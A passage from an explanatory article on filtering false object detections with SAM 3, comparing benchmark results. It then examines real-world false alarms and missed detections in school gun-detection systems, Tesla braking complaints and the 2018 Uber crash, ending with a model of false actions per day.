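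4. If one of these has a confidence above a cut-off, the filter accepts the detector's box. Otherwise it marks the box as OOD.

The filter needs no training on the ID classes. Görnhardt and colleagues tested it with Deformable DETR on part of the VOS benchmark, using the first 400 images of most sets and 200 from BDD100K. They compared it with RONIN, which uses an image generator to repaint the inside of each box as the named class, then measures how much the object has changed. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, both in percent.

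| Filter | PASCAL-VOC, COCO | PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RONIN | 25.4 / 92.3 | 18.9 / 93.1 | 26.0 / 92.9 | 23.3 / 91.9 |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 6.6 / 97.5 | 16.5 / 94.6 | 4.6 / 98.5 | 5.0 / 98.4 |
| SAM3-O2D2, any location | 5.2 / 98.1 | 12.0 / 96.2 | 2.0 / 99.4 | 0.7 / 99.6 |

In the last row, SAM 3 only had to find the named class somewhere in the picture, and every score improved. This check works on the benchmark because its OOD images are supposed to contain no known objects. If SAM 3 finds no horse anywhere in an image, every "horse" box in it must be false, wherever the box is.

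Location matters when known and unknown objects share a picture. Görnhardt and colleagues therefore ran the PASCAL-VOC detector on all of COCO's validation images and labelled each box by the object it covered. FPR95 was 16.2% with the location check and 20.6% without it, compared with 51.2% for RONIN. The test ignored boxes that matched no labelled object, so it doesn't measure false detections on background such as bare grass.

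Some of the errors on OpenImages come from known objects in the benchmark's OOD images, such as a plainly visible bottle that both the detector and SAM 3 reported. Earlier audits suggested that such objects alone could give even a perfect filter an FPR95 of about 12% for PASCAL-VOC, which is close to the figures here. The estimate for BDD100K was about 13%, but SAM3-O2D2 scored 3.3% on the complete image sets. Either few of this detector's boxes lie on known objects, or SAM 3 rejects many of the boxes that do.

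The usual 95% setting also rejects fewer correct detections with this filter. On PASCAL-VOC, 4.73 of the 5 percentage points of rejected ID boxes were the detector's mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box on nothing. The other 0.27 points were real objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm.

The filter works less well on small objects, with an FPR95 of 21.7% for small boxes and 3.7% for large ones. It can also accept look-alikes, such as a pineapple detected as a potted plant. Görnhardt and colleagues argue that their method handles near objects well, but their scores combine results for near and far objects.

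SAM 3 has about 850 million parameters, and the check takes about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre processor. RONIN takes 0.48 seconds at its fastest setting. SAM 3 takes 63 milliseconds to encode the image, plus 36 milliseconds to search for one class or 53 to search for three. At about ten images per second, the filter is far slower than KNN and cannot check every frame of ordinary video on one A100.

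Like other OOD filters, SAM3-O2D2 cannot recover a zebra that the detector did not detect. SAM 3 could search for "animal" in every picture, but it would then act as a second detector.

### Had SAM 3 seen the unknown objects before?

The ordinary detector isn't trained to detect the objects in these tests, but SAM 3 was trained on most of these kinds of object. Carion and colleagues list OpenImages, Objects365 and Visual Genome among its training sources. OpenImages supplies half of the benchmark's OOD sets, and its labels include many of the animals that FindMeIfYouCan classes as near, such as the leopard and the fox. SAM 3 also trained on images from BDD100K, one of the two ID sets. The published lists don't show whether it trained on any of the test photographs.

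The benchmark results therefore show that a model with a wide vocabulary can correct one with a narrow vocabulary. They are much weaker evidence that SAM3-O2D2 would reject something that neither model had seen. For PLUM, which uses only the detector's own features, Lee and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 34.4% for PASCAL-VOC and 28.3% for BDD100K with Deformable DETR. The averages for SAM3-O2D2 are 11.5% and 4.8%. The image selections differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what SAM 3 learned from its far larger training set.

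For many uses this is no drawback. Most animals that wander onto a road have common names and appear in plenty of photographs, and a filter that recognises them is useful however it learned to do so. Testing the filter on unfamiliar objects would require categories missing from both SAM 3's training data and the detector's. In SAM 3's own main test, only 7% of the phrases were new to the model. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialised concepts outside its training, such as types of aircraft and medical terms.

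## False detections in use: school gun alerts, unexpected braking and the Uber crash

A benchmark counts every false box equally, whatever its consequences would be, but in a working system, software or people act on some boxes and disregard the rest. On 20 October 2025, a false gun detection outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, led armed police to handcuff a student who had been eating a bag of chips.

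### A bag of chips at Kenwood High School

The county's schools use Omnilert, a commercial system that searches video from ordinary security cameras for guns. The company's monitoring staff review any alert above a set threshold before it goes to the school district (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). District safety staff then confirm or cancel it, and only a confirmed alert should lead to a call to the police. Principals receive the same messages, but only for information.

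Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

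The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice. The students' later legal complaint, summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), alleges that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and made all four kneel before handcuffing and searching them. The officers found no weapon.

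The district corrected the detector's mistake within two minutes, but the correction did not reach everyone who had seen the alert. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message.

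CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the cancellation of the gun alert after the search, but the district's timeline and the students' complaint both place it before the police arrived.

Accounts also differ on what the software mistook for a gun. An Omnilert spokesman told The Banner that the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it caused the alert, and that the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

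This may have been a near-OOD error, since a hand around a shiny packet resembles a hand around a pistol, but that can't be confirmed because Omnilert's training data are not public. If the company had trained the software on many snack bags as background, the detector mistook a familiar object for a gun. In either case, the box was a hallucinated detection because no gun was present.

According to the complaint, the software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun. If so, a somewhat higher confidence threshold would not have removed the alert. Omnilert's reviewers also thought they saw a gun, so they did not remove it either.

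The company at first defended the process, saying that it "functioned as intended", with rapid human verification (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). The school superintendent said much the same. This account fairly describes the first two minutes, but it omits the principal's phone and the call to the precinct, through which the cancelled alert still had an effect.

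The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also warned that schools lose control over an alert once police are involved.

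The same review found no racial bias in the software, a conclusion that Allen's grandfather disputes. In reporting the finding, the Banner emphasised that the software detects objects and does not consider a person's race. A detector designed this way can still make more mistakes on some groups than on others, so comparing false-alert rates between groups of students would be a more direct test of bias.

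On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. They are seeking damages and a court order to stop the schools using such systems until they have proper procedures for checking and cancelling alerts, according to Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a page by the civil rights organisation that represents them. The page also recommends that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before sending officers, and tell the officers that it came from software. In a statement to WMAR-2 News, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

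### Later alerts and toy guns

A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon, WMAR-2 News reported in *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

On 9 December 2025, a Florida middle school went into lockdown after a system made by another company, ZeroEyes, reported a student's clarinet as a gun. According to a police report quoted in News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), the boy held it "in the position of a shouldered rifle". He was wearing camouflage as part of a military costume for a themed dress-up day. An officer was already searching classrooms when dispatchers told him that the rifle might be a band instrument, according to a press report in the AI Incident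 Database.

The pose and the costume may have mattered as much as the clarinet's shape. A test on catalogue photographs of clarinets would not show this, because nobody in them holds a clarinet like a rifle. An evaluator could check by photographing the same student with and without the costume, each time holding the clarinet both like a rifle and like an instrument.

Users also disagree about which alerts are false. The security director of nearby Charles County told The Banner that his schools had had no false positives with Omnilert, but he also described contacting the parents of students whom the system had flagged with toy weapons. He evidently does not count a toy gun as a false positive. ZeroEyes likewise includes fake guns among the more than 1,000 guns it says it has identified. That may be reasonable in a test of vision, since a good replica looks like a gun, but someone deciding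 whether to send armed officers needs to know whether the gun is real.

### How few alerts need the police

The inspector general's figures, as Matthews reports them, make it possible to follow alerts beyond the detector. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the Baltimore County schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures apply to the same flags, then out of every 10,000 flagged objects

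- reviewers discard 9,600;
- the schools receive 400;
- fewer than 4 require a call to the police.

The complaint goes further, alleging that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the figures do not show this, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A ZeroEyes executive told KTNV (*Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*) that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far that year, and that more than 160 of them had led to police apprehensions. That is about 4% of alerts, but the other 96% were likewise not necessarily errors.

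A detector that rarely makes mistakes can also produce a low share of useful alerts. The students' lawyer says Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. If he means alerts that reached the schools, and reviewers had already removed 96% of the flags, the software would be flagging about 300 objects a day. If it examines one frame per second from each of the district's 7,000 cameras, it would process about 605 million frames a day and flag about one in two million. Guns are so rare in schools that even this error rate would produce far more false flags than correct ones.

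The M-HOOD results cannot predict how often a detector will report false detections in use, because every image was chosen to test it on unfamiliar content, while most frames from a school camera show an empty corridor or students carrying ordinary things. Counts on these images can be used to compare two detectors, but not to estimate how often a camera will encounter similar content.

### A gun outside the camera's view

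Omnilert said in its statement on the lawsuit that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome". This is a reason to accept many false flags, if reviewers can handle them and a cancellation reaches everyone who saw the alert.

Omnilert's system was also running at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025, when a student shot and killed another student, wounded one more and then killed himself. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the shooter fired ten shots in 17 seconds. The system raised no alert. The company says he did not show the gun in view of any camera running the software. A student injured in the attack sued in May 2026, arguing that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed its system's limits, including those related to camera placement, lighting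 and distance. No court has yet upheld those claims.

A test that counts false detections would have shown no errors in the system's output that morning. Even a perfect detector can't find a gun that no camera shows, so no image benchmark can measure that part of the failure. Undark also quotes Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, who considers firearm detection algorithms good by scientific standards but says how well they work in the real world is still unknown.

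Detectors also miss objects that are in plain view. Zimmermann and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for cases where a detector returns an empty result although a person is present. Their monitor rejects images for which it predicts such a failure, but it helps less in bad conditions. YOLOv8 found only 71.4% of the people in the rain, snow and fog images that the monitor accepted as safe.

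### Unexpected braking in Tesla cars

A car that reacts to a false detection may brake on a clear road with traffic close behind. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months, and by May 2022 the total had risen to 758. Drivers reported that their cars slowed sharply and without warning while driver assistance was on, sometimes repeatedly on one trip.

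NHTSA opened the investigation without having established that false visual detections caused the braking. Drivers can report that a car braked for no visible reason, but they cannot see what the software detected. The software may have reported an object that was not there, correctly detected a lorry in the next lane but wrongly predicted that it would move into the car's lane, or applied the wrong speed limit. Only the first is a hallucinated detection. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the car's recorded images and the software's output from the seconds before the car braked.

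The complaints don't give a rate of unexpected braking either. There was about one complaint for every 550 cars, but many drivers never complain, and one complaint can describe several incidents. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many miles these cars drove with driver assistance on.

### The one-second delay in Uber's test car

Uber had tried to prevent unnecessary braking in its self-driving test cars by making the software wait before it braked. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs what the software did.

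The car's sensors, which included radar, laser scanners and cameras, detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it failed to detect her steady movement into the car's path.

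About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had worried that false alarms would make its cars brake or swerve violently for no reason, so the software held back its response for one second while it checked the hazard, which left 0.2 seconds to respond.

A rough calculation shows what that second was worth. Take a speed u of 18 metres per second (about 40 mph) and full braking a of 7 metres per second squared. After braking over a distance d, the car's speed v is given by

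v² = u² − 2ad

At 1.2 seconds from impact, the car is 21.6 metres away. If it brakes at once, it reaches the point of impact at about 4.7 metres per second, or 10 mph, and arrives roughly 0.7 seconds later than it would without braking, when the pedestrian may have moved on. If it waits one second before braking, it has 3.6 metres left and arrives at 16.5 metres per second, or 37 mph. Brakes take time to build up force, so the benefit of braking at once would have been smaller than calculated here.

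The delay contributed to the crash, but the Safety Board said the probable cause was that the car's human operator had been looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

Pedestrians were among the software's classes, so Herzberg was not an unknown object in the benchmarks' sense. Her death is relevant here because Uber had tried to reduce false alarms with a delay that applied to every sudden hazard, real or false. A test that counted only unnecessary braking would have recorded that delay as an improvement. Similarly, fine-tuning a detector to treat look-alikes as background can also make it miss real obstacles.

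### From false boxes to false actions

To estimate how often a system will act on false detections, one needs at least two numbers besides the count per image:

false actions per day = false boxes per encounter × encounters per day × share of boxes that last long enough to act on

Suppose a detector draws 0.7 false boxes per image of an unknown object, about the rate for YOLOv10 trained on road scenes and tested on M-HOOD. Suppose also that unknown objects come into a camera's view 200 times a day, that each occasion counts as one image, and that 5% of the false boxes last long enough for the system to respond. The system would then take 0.7 × 200 × 0.05, or 7, false actions a day.

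The first row of the table repeats this example, and the other rows each change one or two of its assumptions. The figure of 0.13 boxes per image is the same detector's count on near out-of-distribution images after fine-tuning. The other changed values are invented.

| Case | Boxes per encounter | Encounters per day | Share that last | False actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 200 | 5% | 7 |
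| Busier location | 0.7 | 2,000 | 5% | 70 |
| Longer wait before acting | 0.7 | 200 | 1% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.13 | 200 | 5% | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuned, remaining boxes more persistent | 0.13 | 200 | 20% | 5.2 |

In the last row, the number of boxes falls by 81%, but the number of false actions falls by only 26%. This could happen if fine-tuning mainly removed weak boxes that would have flickered and vanished anyway. A benchmark of single photographs can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure how long a box would last in video.

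Waiting for several frames is a simple way to remove brief errors. It works less well on a zebra standing at the roadside, because successive frames look nearly the same and the detector is likely to repeat its mistake. Waiting also delays the response to real objects. At 30 frames per second, ten frames take a third of a second, during which a car at 40 mph travels about 6 metres.

The formula counts every action equally, but the harm depends on what the system does. A false "horse" box might add a wrong entry to a wildlife survey, sound a warning to a driver or trigger full braking on a motorway. At Kenwood, the immediate action was a message to fifteen people, which would have done little harm if everyone had seen the cancellation.

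<!-- Editor: no source page was supplied for the Tesla investigation or the Uber crash. Both subsections are written from general knowledge and need checking against NHTSA's file (PE22-002) and the NTSB report (HAR-19/03). The Tesla investigation's present status and the ISO 21448 / ISO/PAS 8800 material are left out for want of a source. -->
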